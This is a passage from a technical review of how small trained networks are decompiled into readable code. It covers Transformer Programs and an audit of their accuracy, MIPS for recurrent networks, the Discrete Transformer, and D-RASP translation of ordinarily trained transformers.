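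The line counts also need care because Lai-Dang and colleagues' definition covers the branches of matching rules and the calls that select, combine and score values, but doesn't mention the MLPs' lookup tables. More seriously, the paper's sample programs show only matching rules, and a matching rule alone doesn't describe a head that blends in continuous scores. The paper reports no comparison of the extracted code's outputs with the network's, so it is unclear whether the shorter programs are complete.

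In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) independently implemented the three changes for frequency ranking, but average token accuracy was 64.98% with them and 81.78% without. All five runs with the changes were less accurate than all five without. This does not refute the original result, because Lee and colleagues used larger networks and wrote their own code. The 2025 paper's main text describes the first change as starting with softmax and ending with sparsemax, but a formula in its appendix does the reverse, so anyone reimplementing the method has to guess which order the team used.

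### Partly right and completely right

Lee and colleagues mainly audited the original method. They used the seven tasks from Friedman and colleagues, plus two addition tasks from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a reproduction study by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. One task is plain addition of numbers with one or two digits, and the other includes hints, letters that mark the place of each digit.

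For each task, Lee and colleagues trained networks in 48 configurations, combining one to four layers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 MLPs per layer. They trained each configuration five times from different random starting values, for a total of 2,160 networks across all tasks.

They measured how often the whole answer was right as well as token accuracy. If the correct sum is 108 and the program outputs 107, two of the three digits are correct, but the answer is wrong. These are the results for the best network on each task:

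| Task | Token accuracy | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The addition program is useless for adding, although three quarters of its output symbols are correct. That figure is inflated because the scoring includes filler symbols that pad unused positions after the answer.

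These are the best results, and they depended heavily on the random starting values. Accuracy on the double histogram ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%, and three of the five runs on plain addition produced no correct answers.

Making the networks deeper barely helped with the bracket tasks. Adding more examples of the same kind lowered the frequency-ranking networks' average token accuracy from 81.78% to 69.16%. Choosing different examples worked better. Lee and colleagues changed the mix of number lengths in the addition data so that 55% of the sums had two two-digit numbers and 25% had two one-digit numbers. The share of correct answers rose from 2.73% to 58.48% for plain addition and from 39.66% to 65.20% with hints. They had also increased the number of examples, so the new mix may not explain the whole gain. Further training runs with more heads reached 76.30% and 84.22%. Adding examples with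 larger counts also fixed a histogram program that had a perfect test score but gave wrong answers on some inputs.

For frequency ranking, the share of correct answers rose from 16.45% to 57.60% after examples were added in which several values tie for most common. The two figures are not comparable, because the second comes from a larger network that was still using soft choices and from a test set with more ties.

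### Losing accuracy on the way to code

A soft network can work well and still convert into a bad program. Lee and colleagues saved one addition network after 71 passes through the training data, when it got 90.50% of whole answers right. When they converted it to Python, the program got 14.16% right.

They required the network to produce both the correct digits and the correct filler after each answer, but judged the program only on its digits, using 5,000 examples. The program had the easier test, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the drop.

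The network was still blending its options at that stage. If a head gets 60% of its input from one variable and 40% from another, later layers can learn to use that mixture. Conversion keeps only the first variable, so the later layers receive input they were never trained on.

Lowering the temperature gradually gives the later layers time to adjust, but it can reduce accuracy. The same addition run continued for 500 passes and ended at 56.12% accuracy. On the double histogram, with improved training data, all five runs exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

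Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the transformer. This is true of the final network, whose choices are all discrete, but not of the soft network from earlier in training. Anyone who uses this method to make a good soft network readable may therefore get a faithful description of a much worse network.

### Is the code readable?

Small pieces of the programs are often easy to follow. In the program for two types of bracket, one head copies the previous token, and an MLP checks whether the current and previous tokens form a mismatched pair such as `(}`. If they do, the MLP outputs 13, and a head in the next layer passes this on to later positions. The number 13 is an arbitrary label, so a reader has to work out from the table that it means "mismatched pair".

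The pieces do not necessarily form an algorithm that a person would recognise. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, a head searches for a 1 when it is near the start of the output and for a 4 when it is further along. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first two places. This hint is sensible because small numbers come first, but it does not determine the output by itself. The program sorts by adding up many such hints, and it gets more than 99% of symbols right.

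Friedman and colleagues concede that the larger programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive", and suggest treating them as collections of features that people can interpret one at a time. In practice, they use a debugger, which helped them find a pair of heads in the sorting program that work together.

Friedman and colleagues made some design choices that favour readable parts over familiar algorithms. In the usual RASP program for sorting, each position selects all smaller values, which is hard to do with a rule that allows only one key value per query value. They also tried rules that allow several key values. The networks performed about as well, but their code was harder to understand.

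Lee and colleagues tried to read two frequency-ranking programs, one from before they changed the training data and one from after. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including blank lines and comments but not the classifier's weights. Each has 64 heads and 32 MLPs.

They traced what both programs do with the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4]. The 4 occurs four times, the 3 twice and the 1 once, so the correct answer is [4, 3, 1]. The first program returns [4, 4, 1].

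The mistake is in the second place of the answer. One head contains this rule:

```
elif position in {1, 2}:
    return token == "4"
```

For the first two places in the answer, the head counts the 4s in the input and correctly gets four. The classifier multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score. In the second place, the scores are:

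| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| This count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without this count, 3 would correctly score slightly higher than 4. The count lowers the score for 3 by much more, so 4 scores highest and appears twice. Because the head computes the same count for the first and second places, and the classifier uses the same weights for both, the count favours 4 over 3 equally in both places, although it should do so only in the first.

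The second program returns [4, 1, 1]. At the second position, a head correctly counts two 3s, but this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.129 and raises the score for 1 by 2.142. The final scores are 13.771 for 1, 13.766 for 4 and 9.036 for 3, so the program avoided the first program's mistake by only 0.005 points. It started from different random values, so it is not a corrected version of the first.

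Both explanations are far more specific than anything a reader could easily get from an ordinary transformer's weights, but each covers only one place in one answer. Even there, the explanation is incomplete, because later parts of the program may also use the count, and subtracting the count's direct contribution doesn't remove those indirect effects. Lee and colleagues did not work out either program's complete ranking algorithm.

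They also wrote a correct frequency-ranking program by hand, using the same kinds of components. It has only two layers, but it needs a lookup table because a matching rule cannot directly test whether one position comes before another, which is necessary for breaking ties. The table grows roughly as the input length raised to the power of the number of symbols. For eight positions and six symbols, that is about 262,000 entries. A shorter construction may exist, but ordinary Python needs only one line:

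```
sorted(set(s), key=lambda v: (-s.count(v), s.index(v)))
```

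## How does a small trained network become a Python program?

Transformer Programs are long partly because their rules and lookup tables spell out every case separately. MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) also builds lookup tables, but then searches for a short formula that produces the entries in each table. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS as a proof of concept that a computer can turn a trained network into Python without a person inspecting the network.

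MIPS works on recurrent networks. With x for the input, h for the state and y for the output, these have the form:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Both f and g are small MLPs. A Python loop can have the same structure, with a few variables for the state, a line that updates each variable, and a line that computes the output. MIPS has to work out the variables and the contents of those lines. The older automaton methods instead numbered the states and listed the transitions.

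### Searching for the smallest network

Given a task, MIPS trains its own networks and looks for the smallest one that learns it, rather than starting from an existing network. Five numbers describe a network's size: how many numbers its state holds, and the width and depth of both f and g. Within the limits Michaud and colleagues set, there are about 75 million combinations.

MIPS ranks these sizes, preferring few layers, then a small state, then narrow layers. It trains five networks of one size from different random starting values. If none gets every example in a test batch right, it jumps further down the list and tries again. After the first success, it uses binary search to look for an earlier size that also works. This can miss the smallest size that works, because a size may fail in all five runs and still be large enough.

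The state sizes often made sense. For the task of outputting the number from k steps ago, the search found networks whose state holds k + 1 numbers, enough for the current number and the k before it. But an auditor has to work with an existing network, which will rarely be the smallest one that could perform the task.

### Removing arbitrary choices from the weights

Even the smallest network's weights usually look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, a network that keeps a running total could add each input to its state and output the state, or it could subtract three times each input from its state and output the state divided by −3. Both give the same outputs. A network with several numbers in its state can also mix them, for example by storing the sum and difference of two variables instead of the variables themselves.

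MIPS uses this freedom to rewrite the network in a simpler form. It multiplies the state by a matrix and adjusts the surrounding weights to cancel the effect. Five steps, which Michaud and colleagues call normalisers, always run in the same order:

1. **Whitening** rescales the state so that it varies equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step's arithmetic more stable.
2. **Jordan normal form** chooses coordinates in which the state's variables affect one another as little as possible. Where they can't be fully separated, one variable may pass its value to the next, as in a queue. Small training errors can completely change the exact form, so MIPS treats nearly equal values as equal.
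3. **Toeplitz** simplifies how the input enters the state, ideally so that it goes into only one variable of each linked group.
4. **De-biasing** removes constants that the next update would ignore and moves them into the output formula.
5. **Quantisation** rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The effect is easy to see in the program for adding up the last five numbers. These are its main lines without the normalisers:

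```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
y = -d + 483
```

With them, the program keeps the last five numbers in a queue and adds them:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
y = a + b + c + d + e
```

In both versions, the last line uses the updated variables.

### Turning states into bits and integers

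The network's state still consists of decimal numbers, but the program needs discrete values. MIPS runs the network on its training examples and collects the states it reaches. For binary addition, 10,000 of these states form four tight clusters, which matches the number of values two bits can take.

The clusters aren't labeled with bit values, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four, so this method only suits very small states.

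When the state stores integers, its values form a regular grid, or lattice. The lattice is often skewed and has gaps, because some combinations never occur in training. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, and MIPS might observe the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5, so the spacing is 1.5. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 leaves 1.5, 3.0, 6.0 and 7.5, and dividing by the spacing gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 is missing because its value, 4.7, was not observed.

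An offset of 1.7 would fit just as well and give 0, 1, 3 and 4. A spacing of −1.5 would also work, but the integers would be in descending order. Such arbitrary choices probably explain some odd-looking programs. For example, the extracted program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts every input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

To find the spacing, MIPS computes the greatest common divisor of the gaps by dividing one by another and continuing with the remainder. Noise can make this fail. If two gaps that should be 3.0 and 1.5 come out as 3.01 and 1.49, the first remainder is 0.03 instead of 0, and continuing would give a useless spacing of 0.01. MIPS therefore stops once the remainder falls below a cut-off. It tries many cut-offs and keeps the lattice that describes the states most briefly, with small integers and small errors.

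For states with several numbers, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells. If f is linear, MIPS can read the lattice's directions straight from the weights, which is quicker.

### Finding formulas for the tables

MIPS can now write f and g as lookup tables. In the binary adder, the state holds two bits, a and b, and each step reads one bit from each number, c and d. The table for f has 16 rows, but the old value of a makes no difference, and only the number of ones among b, c and d matters:

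| Ones among b, c and d | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of input and output values. When the values are bits, MIPS can always write a logical formula that lists the cases in which the output is 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes a formula based on their sum. It then keeps the shortest correct formula.

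For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tests every formula of up to six symbols made from variables, constants and a few operations, such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. The formula must match 100 data points. If no formula matches them, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the program still runs but gives wrong answers.

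For adding two ten-bit numbers, MIPS produced a program that amounts to this shorter version, which keeps its two formulas:

```
def add(s, t):
    b = 0
    total = []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        a = b ^ c ^ d
        b = b + c + d > 1
        total.append(a)
    return total
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or" (XOR), which here gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their bits from the lowest upwards:

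| Step | b before | c (from 3) | d (from 1) | Output a | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output 0, 0, 1 is 4 in binary, with the lowest bit first. The variable b is the carry, and the program uses the same ripple-carry method that people use on paper. Nobody had programmed carrying into the network or MIPS. Michaud and colleagues also proved this program correct for ten-bit numbers.

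Other extracted programs are harder to recognise. The bitwise AND task only requires `c and d`, but its program has two state variables, and the formula for one of them lists six combinations of four bits. That formula depends on values left over from the previous step, but they never affect the answer. They matter only when the inputs differ, and the other variable is then 0, which forces the output to 0. The network's state probably did contain this useless information, so the program may describe the network accurately. Leaving the information out would then make the program easier to read but less accurate.

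The program for a weight on a spring poses a different problem. In the task, the force is the input minus the position, the force changes the velocity, and the velocity changes the position. The extracted program has these lines:

```
next_a = a + b - x - 57
next_b = -a + 121
y = -a + 64
```

Substituting one line into another shows that each new position is the last position, minus the one before it, plus the input. This is mathematically the same as the original rule, but the program has no variable for velocity, so a reader looking for it would have to derive it with algebra.

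### What MIPS could and couldn't extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, most of which involve turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into another list. For 32 of the tasks, MIPS produced a Python program that got every answer right. They had excluded any task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so the score measures how often extraction works once training has succeeded.

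Results varied greatly with the kind of formula that MIPS needed to find:

| Tool for finding the formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formulas | 15 | 10 |
| General formula search | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

In 11 of the 32 solved tasks, the correct output is the number from some steps back or the sum of the last few numbers. MIPS was therefore reliable on linear tasks but usually failed when it needed the general formula search.

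GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 of the tasks. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but failed on 11 that it did. Michaud and colleagues sensibly used the comparison only to show that the two approaches complement each other, because the conditions were very different. GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-number lists and had three attempts, while each MIPS training run processed at least 40 million examples. GPT-4 Turbo's results also seem partly due to luck, since it could write a program for the sum of the last four, five, six or seven numbers but not for the last two or three.

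The comparison dates from January 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models. Results on related problems are mixed. Li and Ellis (2024) reported in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* that language models had made strong progress on typical list and string tasks but still had weaknesses. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt per problem in four areas of program synthesis. Specialised symbolic tools did about as well or better in every area, and were faster.

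*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) adds a statistical method for choosing which inputs to query. On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering programs from examples, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language-model agent alone.

Current language models would probably solve most of the 62 tasks, many of which take only a line or two of Python. They would make MIPS less useful for writing programs but would not replace it as a decompiler, because a language model given only examples has no information about how the network works.

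Michaud and colleagues identify noise in the hidden states as one of two main reasons for MIPS's failures. In the task |current| − |previous|, the states nearly formed a lattice, but MIPS assigned the wrong integer to a few of them. A person could still guess the rule from the resulting table, but the formula search requires an exact match, so it found nothing. Training on a smaller range of numbers might help.

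MIPS also has trouble with continuous computation, because it assumes that the state takes a limited set of separate values. A recurrent network can also store information as a smoothly varying quantity. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures on the majority tasks, where the network must output the most frequent number so far, to this kind of storage. MIPS would need decimal variables to describe such networks.

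Some networks also seem to have been much messier than their tasks required. MIPS found the formula `(b+a)%3` for a running sum modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. For modulo 8, the smallest network the search found had a state of 67 numbers, while a program needs only one variable.

### A transformer made of numbers and pointers

MIPS relies on a single state that summarises all the input so far. Transformers have no such state, and superposition can mix their variables. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by training a modified transformer, the Discrete Transformer, and then extracting formulas from its parts.

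The model's residual stream is a list of numbers, each of which is one variable. Every attention head or MLP appends a new number to the list instead of adding to existing ones, so no two variables overlap. Unlike most variables in a Transformer Program, these can be any decimal number.

An attention head works as a pointer. At each position, it picks one position to read and copies one number from there unchanged. Each small MLP reads two numbers and produces one. The final output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

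Once a falling temperature has made the network's choices definite, Zhang and colleagues convert it in three steps:

1. They test each head for two patterns. A head may always read from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position, or it may read the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.
2. They record each MLP's inputs and outputs and use PySR, a symbolic regression tool, to find a formula. PySR repeatedly changes and combines candidate formulas and keeps the ones that fit well for their length.
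3. They start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace every remaining variable with its definition until only the original inputs are left.

Some heads fit neither pattern, but Zhang and colleagues report that these had no real effect on the programs. In the bitwise AND network, for example, nothing used the output of the one unmatched head. The two patterns don't cover everything attention can do, and the researchers added a third for a task that looks up a value by its key.

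### Checking an extracted formula by hand

One of the tasks is to compute the XOR of the last two bits. In the extracted program, V0 is the current bit, and V1 and V2 are both copies of the previous bit, because two heads learned the same thing. The rest is arithmetic:

```
V3 = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Nothing here looks like XOR. But with x for the current bit and y for the previous one, multiplying everything out gives roughly 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. The printed coefficients are rounded to two decimal places, which probably explains the small discrepancies, and Zhang and colleagues simplify the formula to x + y − 2xy. It is correct for all four pairs of bits:

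| x | y | x + y − 2xy | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The formula is exact for bits but not for other numbers. If x is 2 and y is 1, it gives −1.

A task can have more than one correct program, and the architecture strongly influences which one comes out. To output the larger of the last two numbers, x and y, the network normally uses an MLP to compute y + ReLU(x − y). If x is 5 and y is 3, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the network learned to point an attention head at the larger number and copy it.

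Extra capacity made the programs longer. A network with four layers, each with four heads and four MLPs, became a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers. Penalizing the output weights during training reduced this to 22 lines, and the program remained accurate.

### How the Discrete Transformer compares with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks on whole numbers and five on decimals. The extracted programs were completely accurate on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks, after rounding to the nearest integer. These are the other four:

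| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a binary number by 3 (`div_3`) | failed | 0.67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`) | failed | 0.02 |
| Balanced parentheses | failed | 0.98 |
| Binary addition (`bit_addition`) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The Discrete Transformer did not solve any whole-number task that MIPS had failed, and it fell slightly short on binary addition, MIPS's best example. It did extend the approach to decimal tasks, which MIPS can't handle. The typical error was below 0.01 on all five of these tasks, which include a moving average and a damped oscillator.

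The first two extracted programs probably failed because they reproduced networks that had never learned their tasks. On `div_3`, the network's training loss was 0.22, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.47, and the program's error was also 0.47. On `magnetic`, the network and the program both had errors of about 10.6.

The selection of tasks also favours the method. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operations cannot express, such as checking for a palindrome. The 29 tasks also exclude the majority tasks, where a network that handles decimals might have had an advantage over MIPS. The paper credits MIPS with perfect scores on finding the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, but MIPS's published results do not include those tasks.

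Tasks that need a running state differ between the two methods as well. A recurrent network has to keep track of the state itself, but the Discrete Transformer also receives earlier outputs, much like a scratchpad. Its program for a running total consists mainly of two lines:

```
V1[9:] = V0[:-9]
output = 1.00*V0 + 1.00*V1
```

The sequence apparently holds ten inputs followed by the totals so far. The next input is nine places before the latest total, so the program only has to add those two numbers. Because this distance is fixed at nine, the program works only on lists of exactly ten numbers, whereas the update rule MIPS found for running totals works at any length. When earlier answers are available, even computing the parity of a whole string requires only the XOR of two bits.

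Limiting each MLP to two inputs keeps the formula search manageable, but it can make training harder. A two-layer network failed to learn the parity of the last three bits with two inputs per MLP but succeeded with three. Two XOR steps, one in each layer, would have solved the task, but training did not find this solution.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design trades expressive power for readability. Because a head copies one number and an MLP combines only a few, a task that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input grows. They also had to restore soft attention for an extra task that required averages. Their benchmark networks had only one or two layers, and they leave larger models and richer kinds of program to future work.

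## Can an ordinarily trained transformer be decompiled?

MIPS and the Discrete Transformer both begin by training a network that suits the extraction. In their 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues instead start from small transformers with the GPT-2 design and standard training, and add nothing to make them readable. In their conference slides, they call this the first method, to their knowledge, that converts naturally trained transformers to RASP.

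The method first rewrites the whole transformer as an equivalent program, then prunes it and, where possible, replaces learned parts with simple named operations.

### A dialect with softmax in it

The target language is D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). It has two kinds of variable. An activation variable holds a vector at each position of the input, and a selector holds a number for each pair of positions. Every program starts with the activation variables `token`, which holds the symbol at each position, and `pos`, which holds the position itself. Both use Tracr's categorical encoding, with one slot per possible value.

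| D-RASP operation | What it computes at position i | Transformer component |
|---|---|---|
| `select(q, k, op=A)` | a score q(i)ᵀ A k(j) for every position j up to i | the scores of an attention head |
| `aggregate(s, v)` | the average of v over those positions, weighted by the softmax of the scores s | the averaging step of the head |
| `element_wise_op(v1, v2, ...)` | any function of the values at position i | MLP |
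| `project(v, op=A)` | a score A v(i) for each possible output token | output matrix |

The matrix A in a `select` is a table of scores. If q and k are both `token`, the entry in row b and column a is the score that a position holding token b gives to a position holding token a. A selector can also depend on the key alone, and a program can add several selectors together before the softmax.

The earlier dialects either read a single position or weight all selected positions equally. Real attention can do both and anything in between, so a language for exact translation needs softmax.

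D-RASP is closely related to C-RASP, the counting dialect that predicts length generalisation. Huang and colleagues proved that the two compute the same functions if D-RASP programs don't use `pos`, round the results of their operations to a fixed number of bits, and only use matrix entries that are either −∞ or the logarithm of a positive fraction.

The logarithms are there because softmax takes exponentials, so a score of log 2 becomes a weight of 2. Suppose each b gets a score of log 2 and each a gets 0. If there are A a's and B b's, the b's receive 2B / (2B + A) of the attention. That is more than half exactly when 2B is greater than A, which C-RASP can check by counting.

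### Rewriting the network exactly

Earlier translations from transformers to logic usually contain one formula for each number in the residual stream. Those numbers seldom mean anything individually, so the formulas don't either. Huang and colleagues instead create a variable for each path that information can take through the network.

At the start, the residual vector at position i is E token(i) + P pos(i), where E holds the token embeddings and P the position embeddings. An attention head in the first layer gives position j the score

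(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E token(j) + P pos(j))

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The one that compares tokens with tokens is

token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(j)

The product in brackets is a single matrix with one row and one column per token, however wide the residual stream is. The multiplication sums over the stream's unlabelled dimensions, leaving a matrix whose rows and columns are all labelled with tokens. The other three terms compare tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions, and each of the four terms becomes a `select`.

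The head's output splits the same way. Its attention shares give an average of the tokens, a1, and an average of the positions, a2. The real head adds VE a1 + VP a2 to the residual stream. The program keeps a1 and a2 as separate variables and multiplies VE and VP into whichever matrices use a1 and a2 next.

This quickly gives a readable result for the toy majority network from the start of the report. All attention scores are zero, so after `a a b` the variable a1 is (2/3, 1/3), the share of each letter. Without the toy's optional MLP, the matrix that turns a1 into output scores is UVE, where U is the output matrix. E puts the letters in the first two slots, V copies these to the last two, and U reads the last two, so the product is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The program therefore uses each letter's share as its score.

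For any transformer with one layer and one head, the translation has 13 lines. These are the lines with the matrices left out:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
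logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

The MLP is the main obstacle to making the program readable. It is nonlinear, so matrices cannot be multiplied through it, and its output m stays in the network's original coordinates, which have no names. The program is exact at this stage, but a reader can't yet interpret m.

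Huang and colleagues prove layer by layer that the translation works at any depth. If the variables, multiplied by their matrices, add up to the residual stream before a layer, then the selectors add up to the layer's true attention scores. The new variables then add up to the stream after the layer.

### The obstacle of layer normalisation

The proof needs one assumption. Before an attention step or an MLP uses the residual vector x, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned γ and adds a learned β. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of different paths affect one another and no longer simply add up. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division with a negligible effect on the network's behaviour:

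(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

Everything on the right is linear, so the program can absorb it into its matrices.

In support, they cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned trained language models to meet this condition with little loss of performance. This shows that transformers can manage without the division after extra training, but a decompiler needs to replace it with a constant in the network as it stands. Huang and colleagues tested this directly by learning only the constants and comparing the result with the original network. Whether the assumption held determined which networks they could decompile.

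### Why the program explodes

A path records where a piece of information started and which heads have moved it since. In each layer, the information either stays in place or goes through one of H heads, so a network with L layers has (1 + H)ᴸ paths from each of `token` and `pos`. A network with four layers of four heads has 5⁴, or 625, paths from each. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 2.3 × 10¹³.

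The number of lines grows faster still, because each head needs a selector for every pair of variables. This is why the translation of the four-layer network that finds the most frequent character has 16,201,616 lines. That count is for a program in which each MLP is written as a sum of smaller MLPs with one input each, which doubles the number of variables in every layer. Each layer then multiplies the number of variables by 10, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. In the last layer, each of the four heads needs 2,000 × 2,000 selectors, for a total of 16 million, or about 99% of the program.

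### Cutting what makes no difference

Huang and colleagues prune with causal interventions, meaning they change something inside the network and measure the effect. To remove a connection, they replace its signal with a constant vector that is the same for every input and position, so the connection carries no information. They train this vector to disturb the predictions as little as possible.

Testing millions of connections one at a time would take too long, so each gets an adjustable gate, and gradient descent sets all the gates together. It minimises

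difference from the original predictions + λ × expected number of remaining connections

A larger λ gives a shorter and usually less accurate program.

They also avoid writing out the full program. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs. Each connection stands for every path that runs through it, so pruning one can remove thousands of lines before they are written. They then expand the remaining connections into separate paths and prune those. Finally, they expand the attention scores into pairs of variables and prune again.

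During the second round, they also try to replace each MLP with a sum of newly trained MLPs that together imitate it. Each new MLP takes only one input, because functions of one variable are easier to understand. In the finished programs, 88% of MLP operations have a single input.

For the most-frequent-character task, pruning leaves only three of the 13 lines above, those for `a1`, `logits3` and `prediction`. Even the 16-million-line program reduces to essentially the same three lines.

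### Replacing numbers with names

After pruning, the matrices still contain learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace each matrix with a pattern from a small library. One pattern is the identity matrix, which they write as `k==q` because it selects positions where the key equals the query. Another is the shifted identity, `k==q-1`. Others select every third position, favour later positions, or attend to a special marker such as the start of the input. They accept a pattern if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning. If no pattern fits a matrix, they train it to have as many zeros and whole numbers as possible.

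MLPs have their own library of candidate functions, which includes passing the input through unchanged, "hardening" it so that the largest number becomes 1 and the rest 0, and forming every combination of several inputs. To test a candidate, the method runs it and the MLP on 20,000 sample values and finds the matrix that best converts the candidate's output into the MLP's. It then replaces the MLP with the candidate and checks whether the program still matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. The replacement also solves the problem of the unnamed variable m, because a known function applied to named slots produces an output with named slots.

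If nothing fits, the method shows heat maps of sample inputs beside their effects on later steps, and a person must find the rule. A common shortcut in interpretability is to multiply an MLP's output directly by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Huang and colleagues argue that this can mislead when the output first passes through an attention head, so they also multiply by that head's matrix.

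### Which networks they could decompile

The researchers trained transformers with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens and test inputs up to 150. They tried many combinations of settings and kept the network that generalised best on each task, plus some others for comparison. For the formal languages, the network had to list all symbols that could legally come next at each position.

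A program counted as a success if it matched the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. This table gives the results for the algorithmic tasks, with two figures where they decompiled two networks:

| Task | Network accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Match accuracy of the finished program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 98.4%, 99.7% | 99%, 100% |
| Most frequent bit | 100% | 100% |
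| Three interleaved bit majorities | 91.7%, 97.9% | 80%, 97% |
| Sorting | 100% | 90% |
| Counting from one number to another | 94.8%, 99.3% | 92%, 86% |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 99.1% | 94% |
| Reversing without repeated tokens | 99.2%, 99.6% | 95%, 98% |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 99.7%, 99.8% | 91%, 99% |
| Copying with repeats | 0% | none |
| Parity | 63.2% | none |
| Binary addition | 0% | none |

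They decompiled a network for each of the eight tasks on which some network generalised, and none for the other three. Including the comparison networks, they examined 31 and could decompile exactly the 13 that were at least 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150. This agreement is weaker evidence than 31 separately trained networks would give, because 11 of the 31 are snapshots from two training runs.

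A larger test weakens the pattern slightly. Generalising and being decompilable clearly go together, but neither guarantees the other. The test used ten networks for each of the eight tasks, differing only in their random seed. On the interleaved majorities, none of the ten generalised, but two were decompiled. On reversing, eight generalised and nine were decompiled. On copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised and seven were decompiled.

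The formal languages gave a more mixed result. Networks generalised on 14 of the 17 languages. Huang and colleagues decompiled nine of those 14, and none of the three on which networks did not generalise. Three of the nine programs contain no attention. For strings made of 1s, the program is a fixed set of scores. For `10` repeated any number of times, and for a's followed by b's, c's, d's and e's, it is a table of the symbols that can follow the current one. These three programs are correct, but they are weak evidence that the method can decompile attention.

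Decompilation failed on five languages where the network did generalise, with 100% accuracy at every tested length. These failures came from layer normalisation. One of the five is the language of brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and 12. A depth of three surely doesn't need a more complicated algorithm than a depth of four, so this looks like a limit of the method, not the task.

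Another of the five is the set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP cannot express it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network scored so well because they did not design especially hard test strings.

### Copying with an induction head

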